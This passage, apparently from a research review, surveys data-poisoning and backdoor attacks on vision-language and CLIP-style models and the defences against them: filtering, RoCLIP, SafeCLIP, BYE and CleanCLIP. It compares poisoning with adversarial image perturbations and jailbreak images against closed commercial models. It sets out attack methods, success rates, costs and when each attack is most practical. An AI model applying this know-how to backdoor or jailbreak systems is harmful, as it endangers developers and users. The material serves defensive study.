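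Similarity filters work best with a contrastive model that has never trained on the poison. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman instead trained a model on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 0.005% of them poisoned, and used that same model as the filter after one pass through the data. To remove 75% of the poisoned pairs, they had to discard 15.7% of the clean ones, and to remove 95%, they had to discard 38.1%. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, removing 75% of the poisoned pairs would have meant discarding 98.3% of the clean ones.

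They then trained models on the filtered data. With 75% or 85% of the poisoned pairs removed, the targeted attack still succeeded more than half the time, compared with 93.75% without a filter. (The paper's table gives 58.3% and its text 53.84%, which match 7 of 12 and 7 of 13 target images.) The researchers knew which pairs were poisoned when they chose the thresholds, so a real developer filtering with the same model would have done worse. However, that model had already begun to learn the false pairs, so the test is weak evidence against filtering with a separate, clean CLIP.

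Anomaly detection looks for examples that affect training unusually. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates suspicious examples by their gradients and then trains the model to unlearn them. In the *CleanCLIP* experiments, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million, ABL found 65% of the pairs with a visible patch and 54% of those with a faint overlay. When the poisoned images had correct captions, it found 3 of the 1,500. The attacks still succeeded 88% to 99.9% of the time.

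Finding 65% of the 1,500 patch examples still left about 530. In the same study, 75 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 95%, so the backdoor would still work if a filter removed 95% of the examples. ABL did better on COCO, a smaller dataset. Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, found that it cut the success rate of a patch backdoor there from 91% to 6%, although a backdoor that slightly warps the image still worked every time.

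### Breaking false pairs during training

Filters miss some poison, so several defences try to stop the model from learning it. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's RoCLIP relies on a difference early in training, when the model's representations of an image and its caption become similar more slowly if the pair is false. Thousands of correct pairs push pictures of dogs towards captions about dogs, but few pairs push them towards captions about basketballs.

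RoCLIP keeps a constantly changing pool of random captions, about 2% of the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. A dog photograph with a poisoned caption about a basketball will probably get a caption about a dog, or at least not one about a basketball. The other passes use the ordinary contrastive loss, because captions from the pool fit the images less well. RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the images at random and changes words in the captions.

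*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes SafeCLIP, a later method that creates a similarity filter without needing a clean model. For the first five passes, SafeCLIP trains the image and text encoders separately, without comparing any image with its caption, so that similar images group together and so do similar captions. It then runs one pass of contrastive training at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This connects images and captions loosely, but well enough to show that most false pairs don't match.

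SafeCLIP puts the pairs that very probably match into a "safe set", which held 11% of the data in a test with a million pairs and 18% in one with 3 million. It applies the full contrastive loss only to these pairs and continues to train each encoder separately on the rest. After each pass, it measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

Semantic Shield uses a language model to list visual features that might go with each caption, such as paws or whiskers for a dog. Training matches these features with regions of the image and discourages the vision encoder from attending to regions that match none of them. The contrastive loss also gives less weight to an image-caption pair if the image matches its features poorly overall. A trigger patch may cover a paw in one picture and a tree in another, so it matches no feature consistently.

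| Defence and training data | Targeted attack, before and after | Patch backdoor, before and after | Clean performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP, 1 million pairs | 93.75%, then 12.5% | 78%, then 0% | 10.4%, then 9.3% |
| RoCLIP, retest on 3 million pairs | 93.75%, then 0% | 100%, then 0% | 17.6%, then 7.9% |
| SafeCLIP, 3 million pairs | 93.75%, then 0% | 100%, then 0% | 17.6%, then 18.6% |
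| Semantic Shield, COCO | 82%, then 2.5% | 90.7%, then 0.9% | 81.6%, then 79.5% |

Clean performance in the first three rows is average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets. For Semantic Shield, it is the share of image searches that returned a correct caption in the first ten results. The targeted attack used to test Semantic Shield matched images of dogs in general with boat captions, and the table counts wrong matches in the first ten results.

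RoCLIP is worse for accuracy than its first paper suggests. That paper reports that RoCLIP improved linear probes by up to 10 percentage points, but the comparison model was trained without the random changes to images and captions. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, those changes alone raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 62.1% to 72.9%. Adding the caption pool lowered it to 67.1%. The random changes also provided much of the protection, cutting the targeted attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5% and the backdoor's from 42.3% to 0.33%.

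The same researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, retested RoCLIP in the SafeCLIP paper, using the pool in every second pass. The model lost more than half of its zero-shot accuracy. Part of this loss may come from training RoCLIP for half as many passes as the other models, but they chose the shorter run because longer training makes attacks on RoCLIP more successful.

SafeCLIP has the best results of the three and adds about 30% to training time. The 0% success rates for targeted attacks against it are uncertain, because each comes from 16 target images in a single model. Zero successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. The method also depends on poison being rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, although a patch backdoor at that rate still failed on COCO. In a dataset of 3 million pairs,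 that rate amounts to 15,000 poisoned pairs, far more than Carlini and Terzis needed without a defence.

Semantic Shield's results need replication. Its backdoor tests poisoned 0.01% of the training pairs in two fairly small datasets. The smaller, Flickr30k, has about 30,000 images with five captions each, so the attacker supplied at most about 15 pairs, yet two of the three backdoors worked every time on the undefended model. That is a much stronger attack than Carlini and Terzis's. In the worst case on Flickr30k, the defence lowered caption search performance by about 6 percentage points. Ishmam and Thomas expect the defence to work less well on charts and abstract text, where a language model cannot easily list visual features.

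### Finding poisoned fine-tuning data by attention

Fine-tuning datasets for vision-language models are small enough for a developer to train on them twice. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, use the first run to find the poison. Their method, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), examines attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each image vector when it begins its answer. In a model with a patch backdoor, those weights concentrate on the patch. BYE measures the concentration with entropy:

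H = − Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

Here *aₜ* is the share of attention on image vector *t*. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image vectors, so attention spread evenly across them has an entropy of 6.4. If one vector received 90% and the others shared the rest equally, the entropy would be about 1.0.

In BYE, the developer first fine-tunes a model on the suspect dataset, then runs it on every training example and records the entropy at each layer. BYE selects the layers where the entropy values fall into two clearly separate groups, averages each example's entropy across those layers and discards the examples in the low-entropy group. The developer then fine-tunes again on the remaining examples. BYE requires neither clean data nor knowledge of the trigger.

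Rong and colleagues tested BYE against a backdoor triggered by a small black square in the centre of the image, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. On four datasets, BYE cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 83–99.9% to at most 1.4%. On InternVL 2.5, the rate fell from 77–99.8% to 7–12%. Scores on clean inputs changed by −2.1 to +2.9 points.

A filter can sometimes stop an attack even when it misses a fair number of the poisoned examples. On the captioning dataset, BYE found 80% of LLaVA's poisoned examples, leaving about 200 among roughly 9,000, and the attack then succeeded only 1.4% of the time. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that 250 examples with a white square had almost no effect. The result is less reassuring about attacks that use trigger words or mismatches between image and question, because those needed fewer examples.

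BYE may also miss those triggers. According to *TCAP* (2026), which proposes a different way of using attention, low entropy is characteristic of patches, and other triggers need not lower it significantly. The high poisoning rate probably helped BYE too, since it looks for two groups, and these are harder to find when one contains only a few dozen examples.

### Repairing a trained model

A developer who discovers poison after training could retrain from scratch without it, but fine-tuning the existing model takes much less compute. CleanCLIP fine-tunes a poisoned contrastive model on 100,000 clean pairs, 3.3% as many as the model was originally trained on. It combines the ordinary contrastive loss with a second loss that trains each encoder separately to produce similar vectors for an image (or caption) and a slightly altered copy. The ordinary loss keeps images and captions connected,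 while the second weakens the false connection between the trigger and the target word.

| Treatment of the poisoned model | Success of patch backdoor | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Separate training of each encoder | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both losses together (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

These models' accuracy is so low because they trained on only 3 million pairs. In another test, the researchers planted a backdoor in OpenAI's original CLIP by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. CleanCLIP lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and the model's accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

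The repair depends on having enough suitable clean data. With 50,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still worked half the time. Using 100,000 pairs from COCO left it working 29% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A developer can't use a random sample of the original scrape, because 100,000 of its 3 million pairs would include about 50 of the 1,500 poisoned ones. Applying both losses to poisoned data from the start left three of the four backdoors working at least 88% of the time.

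CleanCLIP is less reliable against attacks without a trigger. When Ishmam and Thomas's attack linked dogs to boats and trains to zebras at once, wrong matches still appeared among the first ten results 89% of the time after CleanCLIP. When the attack linked only one pair of classes, they appeared 6% of the time.

A developer can also clean each image that users submit, without changing the model. Rong and colleagues tried ZIP, which removes possible triggers in two stages using other models. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut the black-square attack's success rate on captions from 83% to 7%, but the caption quality score fell from 71 to 37. On science questions, the attack still worked 66% of the time.

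### Reconstructing triggers and scanning models

A scanner checks a model for backdoors without using its training data. One common approach, trigger reconstruction, searches for a small change that makes the model give the same output for many different inputs. If adding a tiny patch makes an image classifier label nearly every image "bus", the patch is probably a trigger or something close to it. The developer can then reject the model or retrain it to ignore the patch.

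The method suits classifiers with a fixed list of labels, which the scanner can try one by one. A vision-language model can write any text, so the scanner has no such list to try. Rong and colleagues point out that many existing defences of this kind suit models with only one type of input and depend on clean reference data, labels or extra components.

Scanning only the vision encoder avoids the problem of open-ended text, but BadVision's altered encoder scored almost the same as the clean one on the scanner DECREE. Detection can succeed when nobody has tried to hide the pattern, however, as Huang and colleagues showed by finding an accidental backdoor in a public OpenCLIP model. There is much less evidence about scanners for multimodal models than about data filters, and a clean scan is a weak reason to trust a model from an unknown publisher.

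### Whether poison survives ordinary later training

Developers who train in stages can't rely on ordinary later training to remove poison from an early stage. In CleanCLIP's tests, ten passes of ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs barely affected the patch backdoor, and backdoors with a faint overlay or slight warping still worked 98% to 99% of the time. The BadVision backdoor also survived fine-tuning on clean images.

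In the CleanCLIP experiments, fine-tuning the image encoder as a classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, none containing a trigger, cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 0.2% for all four triggers. The learning rate was ten times higher than for the contrastive fine-tuning, so the encoder may have lost the backdoor because its parameters changed more. The loss function also matters, since CleanCLIP's own loss function worked at the lower rate. However, this fine-tuning leaves the developer with a classifier for particular labels, which can't replace a general encoder.

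In earlier "sleeper agent" experiments on text models, backdoors planted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data survived safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) questions whether an attacker would realistically have that access and investigates poison that enters only during pretraining. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in the 2024 experiments, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could cause behaviour that lasted through instruction tuning and training on human preferences.

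*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that both that work and Souly and colleagues showed that pretraining poison survives later training. This overstates the findings of Souly and colleagues, who left open whether their pretraining backdoors would survive. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning mostly removed the planted preferences. Those preferences had no trigger, so ordinary tuning examples may have affected them more directly than they would affect a backdoor with a rare trigger.

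None of these experiments follows false captions from a web scrape through contrastive pretraining and into a finished vision-language model. The closest evidence suggests that a backdoor in the encoder could last, especially if the developer freezes the encoder. But the connector and language model would still have to respond to the changed vectors as the attacker intends.

### Attacks designed against a known defence

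Most of the results above come from attacks that took no account of the defence, and an attacker who has read the defence's paper may do better. Rong and colleagues designed such an attack against BYE. Its F1 score for detecting poison, which reflects both missed poison and false alarms, fell from 96.7 to 83.4. The drop came mostly from false alarms, as clean examples rose from about 1% to 21% of those discarded. The attack still succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

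Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP and the later BadCLIP++ were designed to resist removal and have been more effective against other defences, but BadCLIP++ requires more than write access to the training data.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who developed SafeCLIP, tested poison aimed at its separate training of the image encoder, and it never succeeded. The result is encouraging, but they may not have found the best attack on their own defence. The newer attacks above give more reason for caution about CleanCLIP and similar repairs than about SafeCLIP, which tries to prevent the false association from forming.

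### What each side can see

The defender has the complete dataset and can compare examples, train test models and change the filters as often as time allows. An outside attacker knows only their own examples and any public data in the set. They usually can't see which filters the developer runs, what thresholds those filters use or how many poisoned examples got through.

A defender who holds the training data still doesn't know what to look for, because only the attacker knows the trigger and the intended output. The defender doesn't even know whether the data is poisoned. Suppose a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 300 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean pairs. It flags 270 poisoned pairs and about 30,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs is poisoned. Discarding them all would take less work than reviewing them,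 but would still leave 30 poisoned pairs in the dataset.

Whether 30 pairs would be enough depends on the attack. In the CleanCLIP experiments, 75 pairs worked, while Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack sometimes needed only three. Many filters, datasets and encoders are also public, so an attacker who expects a developer to use them can practise on a copy of the pipeline. Developers can make this practice less useful by keeping some checks private.

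## Whether poisoning is less practical than altering inputs after deployment

According to two recent surveys, attacks on training require access that attacks on deployed models do not. This view is close to the common claim that poisoning is the less practical attack. Whether that claim is true depends on how hard each kind of access is to get and what the attacker can do with it.

### What the surveys claim

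Ye and colleagues say that attacks on training typically require access to the training data. Separately, they say that attacks on deployed models are "the most prevalently employed form of attack" because these attacks don't change the model's parameters or architecture. Li and colleagues define data poisoning as "assuming attacker access to the training set" and say that attackers who perturb inputs don't need that access.

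These statements are about access and prevalence, and neither shows which attack is more practical. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy supports the point about access for backdoors with artificial triggers, because these require the attacker to control inputs as well as training data.

The evidence on prevalence comes from research papers. The tables in Ye and colleagues' survey list 28 attacks on deployed models and 7 on training, and Jain and colleagues put 11 of their 65 works in the training category. These figures measure what researchers study, which may differ from what attackers do. A poisoning experiment needs new training runs for every setting, while a perturbation experiment needs only a finished model. That extra work would keep the number of poisoning papers low even if real attackers found poisoning easy.

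Jain and colleagues' count is also lower because they include only peer-reviewed work on systems with a language model at the core. The language-model requirement excludes attacks on contrastive models such as CLIP, including Carlini and Terzis's attack, the starting point for much of the research on multimodal poisoning.

Li and colleagues also argue that attackers of multimodal systems need less access than attackers of older ones, because compromising one type of input or one component can be enough. But this helps both kinds of attacker. In their table, BadVision, which tampers with an encoder's parameters, has the same relaxed requirement.

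### Why a poisoner works at a disadvantage

Poisoning may be less practical than altering inputs after deployment because the poisoner has to place examples before the developer collects the data, usually without knowing when that will be. The poisoner also can't see how the developer then filters the data. If the finished model behaves normally, the poisoner can't tell whether a filter removed the examples, later training weakened their effect, or there were too few of them.

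The poisoner must also wait for feedback until the developer releases the model, perhaps months later, and each training run gives only one result. With a closed model, the poisoner may not know which datasets the developer used.

Someone who alters inputs can upload a picture, read the answer, change the picture and try again within minutes. Ye and colleagues report that in 2023, Dong and colleagues made images that caused Google's Bard to give wrong descriptions 22% of the time. Dong and colleagues had no access to Bard's parameters and computed the changes on other models. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

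1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 92%

A poisoner with the same 22% chance per training run would need ten runs to have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer trained a new model every six months, that would take five years.

The 92% figure is only an illustration, because Bard is an old system and the attempts may not be independent. If 22% of the images fooled it every time and the rest never did, resubmitting one image ten times would still succeed only 22% of the time. The attacker would have to make ten different images, and some of these might fail for the same reason, which would put the true chance below 92%. For example, they might all exploit a quirk of a public encoder that Bard's encoder doesn't share.

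The attacker also needs to be able to retry. Someone testing pictures on their own account usually can, unless the provider notices and closes the account. An attacker trying to mislead another person's assistant may get only one chance, but can often practice on the same public model first.

### Whether altered images work on closed models

Quick feedback is less useful if the attacker doesn't know how to change the picture. The most direct way to find a change that works is to follow the model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters. Half of the 28 attacks on deployed models that Ye and colleagues list are white-box. Against a closed model, the attacker typically computes the change on public substitutes and hopes it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed model.

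Images computed to make one model comply with harmful requests mostly failed to work on other models in a large test of open vision-language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used more than 40 models and attacked 30 of them individually. Every image succeeded on the model it was computed for, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or language model. Images computed against eight models at once succeeded on all eight but still failed on others.

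Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images transferred only between very similar models. They trained four models from the same starting parameters on the same dataset, with additional data for three of them. An image computed for the first model raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. When the researchers computed an image against eight models very similar to a target, it usually worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack. An attacker rarely has eight models that similar to a closed commercial model, but might be able to make them for a product built on an open one.

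Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable attacks exist. Their result concerns jailbreaks, in which a model gives answers it was trained to refuse. Making a model misdescribe a picture is easier, and the evidence from 2026 on that kind of attack is very different.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering a picture could make commercial models describe it as a different picture chosen by the attacker. They changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that five public models, three of them versions of CLIP, represented the altered picture much like the target. They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture in no more than 25 words. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o judged this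 description similar enough to the commercial model's description of the target.

The attack succeeded 75% of the time on average against six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, over 1,000 pairs of pictures. Chance similarity explains almost none of this, since the weakest older method in the comparison succeeded 0.1% of the time. In August 2026, the researchers tested five newer models against the two strongest earlier methods, and the table gives the better of the two for each model.

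| Commercial model | Best earlier method | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These rates are well above the 22% on Bard, even though making a model describe a picture the attacker has chosen is harder than making it misdescribe the original. If attempts were independent, three attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the five models. But the high rates on the GPT-5.6 models come from one new method that so far only its designers have tested. Earlier methods did much worse on those models, so an attacker using those methods would need more retries.

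Simple image processing weakened the attack without stopping it. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, success averaged 85.5% across the six commercial models without a defence. It fell to 80.3% with JPEG compression, 60.5% with a filter that smooths out isolated pixels and 58.7% with the most effective cleaning method. Without a defence, all three attacks tested had success rates about ten percentage points higher on this set than on the full set, so the smaller set was probably easier and the rates with defences may also be somewhat too high.

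Closed models remain harder to attack than open ones. Jia and colleagues' method succeeded 86.3% of the time on six open models. The best earlier method succeeded 78.5% of the time on the same open models, but 58.9% of the time on the six commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which proposes another way to make images transfer, attributes the lower success on commercial models to the larger gap between them and the substitute models.

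The two goals probably transfer so differently because they require different behaviour from the language model. To cause a misdescription, the attacker only has to make the encoder produce vectors like those of an ordinary picture. The language model then describes what it receives, as it normally does. A jailbreak image has to make the language model behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid, and the vectors that achieve this may depend on small details of how each model was trained.

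Attackers can also jailbreak a model without using gradients. FigStep, one of the black-box attacks that Ye and colleagues review, presents a forbidden request as text inside an image, where filters designed for typed text may miss it. Researchers have tested related attacks on closed models including GPT-4o and Claude. These attacks are the best support for the claim that altering inputs is more practical, because anyone who can upload a picture can try them and see the result immediately. However, the provider can see them too, and can train the next model to refuse an attack once it becomes known.

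### How well the case against poisoning holds up

Getting write access to training data is easier than the surveys' wording suggests. Poisoning a small part of LAION-400M would have cost an estimated $60, and 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor.

A poisoner can also get feedback sooner by testing the poison on a copy of the open model before releasing it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, as Xu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues did, takes little enough compute that an attacker can try many versions. Such testing is much less realistic for pretraining on hundreds of millions of images, where the attacker would have to rely on small experiments whose results may not hold at full scale.

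The premise of one attempt per training run is true of a single developer. Poison in a public dataset, however, can enter every training run that uses the dataset. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance of leading to a successfully poisoned model. The chance of at least one success would then be

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

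This again assumes independence, but a shared filter could remove the poison from many of these copies at once. Still, a poisoner can also benefit from retries, spread across many developers rather than over time. These retries help an attacker who doesn't mind which model is affected, but do little for one who wants to compromise a particular company's next model.

Poisoning can require less knowledge of the model than altering inputs after deployment. An attacker can write false captions and false answers, such as those in Zhong and colleagues' mismatch attack, without gradients or a substitute model. This advantage shrinks when the poison has to look correct. Jian and Yang's poison often worked much less well on models it was not computed for, a problem similar to the poor transfer of input perturbations between models.

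The same altered picture can serve both attacks. If someone uploads one of Shadowcast's altered photographs of Biden to a deployed model with a similar encoder, the model may immediately describe Trump instead. Placing the photograph in training data takes longer to have an effect, but the effect can extend to photographs of Trump that the attacker has not altered.

The premise about closed models is harder to test. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so someone who supplies a customer's data could backdoor a closed model. Nobody has comparably demonstrated that poisoned web images can survive a commercial developer's filters and every later stage of training, and no outsider could safely or ethically run that experiment without the developer's agreement. The surveys' scepticism about attacks from the web on a particular closed model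 is therefore reasonable, although the evidence is missing partly because the experiment is difficult to do.

### How far each attack reaches and how long it lasts

Poisoning's wider reach has to be weighed against its lower chance of success. The expected number of wrong outputs combines the two:

perturbation: n · p

poisoning: q · N · s

Here *n* is the number of altered inputs the attacker gets to the model, and *p* is the share that work. For poisoning, *q* is the chance that the poison survives filtering and training, *N* is the number of inputs that contain the trigger while the model is in use, and *s* is the attack success rate on those inputs.

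In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 altered images to a product and 67% of them work, producing 670 wrong outputs. Another attacker poisons the product's training data, with a 5% chance of success. The trigger is an ordinary object that appears in one in 10,000 of the billion pictures users submit over the product's lifetime, or 100,000 pictures. If the poisoning succeeds, the backdoor works on 90% of those pictures. The expected number of wrong outputs is therefore 4,500 (0.05 × 100,000 × 0.9), although there is a 95% chance that the poisoning produces none.

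The result is the opposite when the trigger is an artificial patch. Users' own pictures would never contain the patch, so the attacker would have to supply all the triggered images. If the attacker supplies 1,000, the expected number of wrong outputs falls to 45. Poisoning therefore has an advantage in reach mainly when the trigger occurs naturally, such as the mismatch between image and question, or when the attack needs no trigger, as with Shadowcast.

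Some attacks on inputs let the attacker make one artefact and use it many times. Jain and colleagues describe a universal patch, computed once, that disrupts several vision-language models across different tasks. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Gu and colleagues used a single altered image to jailbreak a large population of AI agents. In both cases, the artefact still has to reach every system it affects.

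How long a perturbation remains useful depends on the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues computed a jailbreak image for a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. On the version trained for three passes, the score for harmful and useful answers was about 40%, compared with 87.5% on the original version and 30% without an attack. An attacker may have to compute a new jailbreak image whenever a provider updates a model. Jia and colleagues' misdescription attack remained more effective across releases, with success rates of 67% on GPT-5.4, 70% on GPT-5.5 and 56% to 61% on the three GPT-5.6 models.

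Backdoors can also survive some updates, as BadVision's did. If the developer trains the next model on the same poisoned dataset, that model can learn the false association without any further action by the attacker.

A provider can defend against altered images by adding a new check on incoming images, without retraining the model. Ye and colleagues report that SmoothVLM, which adds random noise to images to disrupt adversarial patches, cut the success rate of attacks on two leading vision-language models to below 5%. Removing a backdoor takes more work, and the developer first has to suspect that something is wrong.

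### AnyDoor, a backdoor effect without poisoned training data

An attacker prepares a backdoor during training, and someone can activate it much later with a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnyDoor, a method that also separates preparation from activation but doesn't change the training data or the model's parameters. AnyDoor prepares the attack with an altered image and activates it with a word in the user's question.

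One argument is that image and text inputs suit different purposes. An image has a huge number of colour values to adjust, so it gives the attacker more control over the model. Text gives less control but is easier to time, because typing a word into a robot's instructions at the right moment is simpler than getting a special patch in front of its camera.

The attacker computes a single pattern *δ* that works on many images and questions. For a sample of images *xₖ* and questions *qₖ*, they choose *δ* to minimise the average of

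w₁ · L(F(xₖ + δ, qₖ + trigger), y\*) + w₂ · L(F(xₖ + δ, qₖ), F(xₖ, qₖ))

As before, *F* is the model, *y\** is the attacker's text and *L* measures the distance between two outputs. The first term rewards the attacker's text when the question contains the trigger word, and the second rewards the model's original answer when it doesn't. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* balance the two terms, and the main experiments used 1 for both.

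This division is nearly the same as the one between the poisoned and clean terms in backdoor training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the attack has to work entirely through *δ*. The attacker doesn't need correct answers to the sample questions, because the model's own answers serve as the reference.

Lu and colleagues tried faint noise over the whole image, patches in the four corners, and a border of noise. The border worked best. With a border 6 pixels wide, computed from 40 pairs of images and questions, LLaVA-1.5 produced the attacker's exact sentence on 89.5% of VQAv2 test questions that contained the trigger. On two other datasets, the rate was 95% or slightly higher. With 160 pairs, the VQAv2 rate rose to 98.5%.

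The pattern also changed answers to questions without the trigger. On VQAv2, these answers scored 45.1 for overlap with the model's original answers, where identical text scores 100. Some of the difference may be harmless rewording, but probably not all of it, because two models that give short answers kept their original answers to only 60.5% and 73% of questions without the trigger. Trained backdoors such as Zhong and colleagues' often change ordinary answers very little. The measures differ, but AnyDoor seems considerably easier to notice in ordinary use.

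It was also less reliable with other triggers and outputs. Over ten randomly chosen pairs of trigger and target text, the average success rate was 65.1%. When the target text was a command to delete an account, written as a function call, success fell to 46.5% on VQAv2 and to zero on the other two datasets. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to too few optimisation steps and expect more steps to help. The failures matter because a command that another program carries out could do more damage than an offensive sentence.

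An attacker using AnyDoor needs white-box access to the model to compute the pattern, and control over the images the model receives for as long as the attack lasts. Lu and colleagues suggest putting a sticker on a robot's camera to add the pattern to everything the robot sees, but they describe their demonstration as mainly conceptual. Real lighting and camera noise could interfere with the pattern. Adding random noise to the images cut the attack's success rate from 89.5% to 74% on VQAv2 and from 95.5% to 45.5% on a set of computer-generated pictures.

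An attacker using AnyDoor can change the trigger word at any time. If a defender discovers it, the attacker can compute a pattern for a new one, whereas a poisoner would have to wait for another training run. But removing the border or sticker that carries the pattern ends the attack, because the attack doesn't change the model. AnyDoor therefore shows that an attacker can imitate a backdoor's delayed activation without touching the training data, but not its persistence or its reach to users whose images the attacker can't alter.

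### Comparing the two attacks

The table describes typical cases. The traceability entries are inferred from how each attack works, because the studies above did not measure how often investigators could identify an attacker.

| | Altering inputs | Poisoning training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every input the attacker wants to affect | Write access before the developer collects the data, and access to inputs too if the trigger is artificial |
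| Knowledge of the model | Its gradients or similar public encoders, but none for text written in an image | None for false captions or answers, but often an encoder or a whole model if the poison must look correct |
| Cost | Computing each image, or one reusable pattern | Placing a few examples to many thousands, and computing them if they must look correct |
| Feedback | Within minutes if the attacker can query the model | Often months for pretraining, and sooner for fine-tuning |
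| Persistence | While the attacker controls the input, and sometimes only until the next model update | Potentially for the model's whole life, unless later training or a repair removes it |
| Reach | Inputs that carry the change | Any user whose input contains the trigger or the targeted subject |
| Traceability | The provider can keep the image and a record of the account that sent it | Domain purchases and dataset accounts leave records, but the developer has to find the poison first |

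Altering inputs gives an attacker better feedback and requires less access to cause a single wrong answer, but poisoning lasts longer and has wider reach. The knowledge an attacker needs, the cost and the risk of being traced depend on the version of the attack. For example, an attacker who sends an altered picture from a personal account is easy to trace, but one who leaves it on a website for an AI agent to find may not be.

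### When poisoning is the more practical attack

For an attacker who can use the product and wants a particular result soon, altering the input is almost always easier than poisoning the training data. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automated moderator already controls the picture, can often test several versions and needs only one to work. Poisoning the moderator's training data months earlier would be slow and uncertain. The same is true of any product that accepts documents from strangers, such as a system that reads suppliers' invoices.

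Poisoning is more practical when the attacker can't reach the model's inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a vision-language model only on scans from its own machines. An outsider can't submit an altered scan, but the hospital may have fine-tuned the model on a public dataset to which outsiders contributed. Poisoning would then be the only available attack of the two. If the hospital instead trained the model entirely on its own records and accepted uploads from patients, an outsider could submit altered inputs but couldn't poison the training data.

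Poisoning is also more practical when the attacker wants to affect pictures taken by other people. To make a model misidentify a politician in every user's photographs by altering inputs, an attacker would have to intercept each photograph. With Shadowcast, which poisons the training data, users' own unaltered photographs trigger the error. Altering a finished model's inputs does nothing for people who want to influence training itself, such as artists who use Nightshade.

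Suppliers of fine-tuning data are especially well placed to poison a model because they can provide whole examples for a fairly small dataset. Ye and colleagues report that in their ImgTrojan attack, a single poisoned image-text pair made a model comply with harmful requests 50% of the time when it later saw that image. Computed jailbreak images rarely transfer between models, so a supplier without access to the model's parameters may find it easier to train the model to respond to a particular image than to compute one that works on an unpoisoned model.

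An attacker with access to both training and inputs may still choose a backdoor because it is more reliable. Faint noise rarely changed MiniGPT-4's descriptions as intended, but it almost always did after Liu and Zhang altered the encoder. The extra preparation makes most sense when a later failure would seriously set the attacker back, for example because they will have only one chance to show the model an image.
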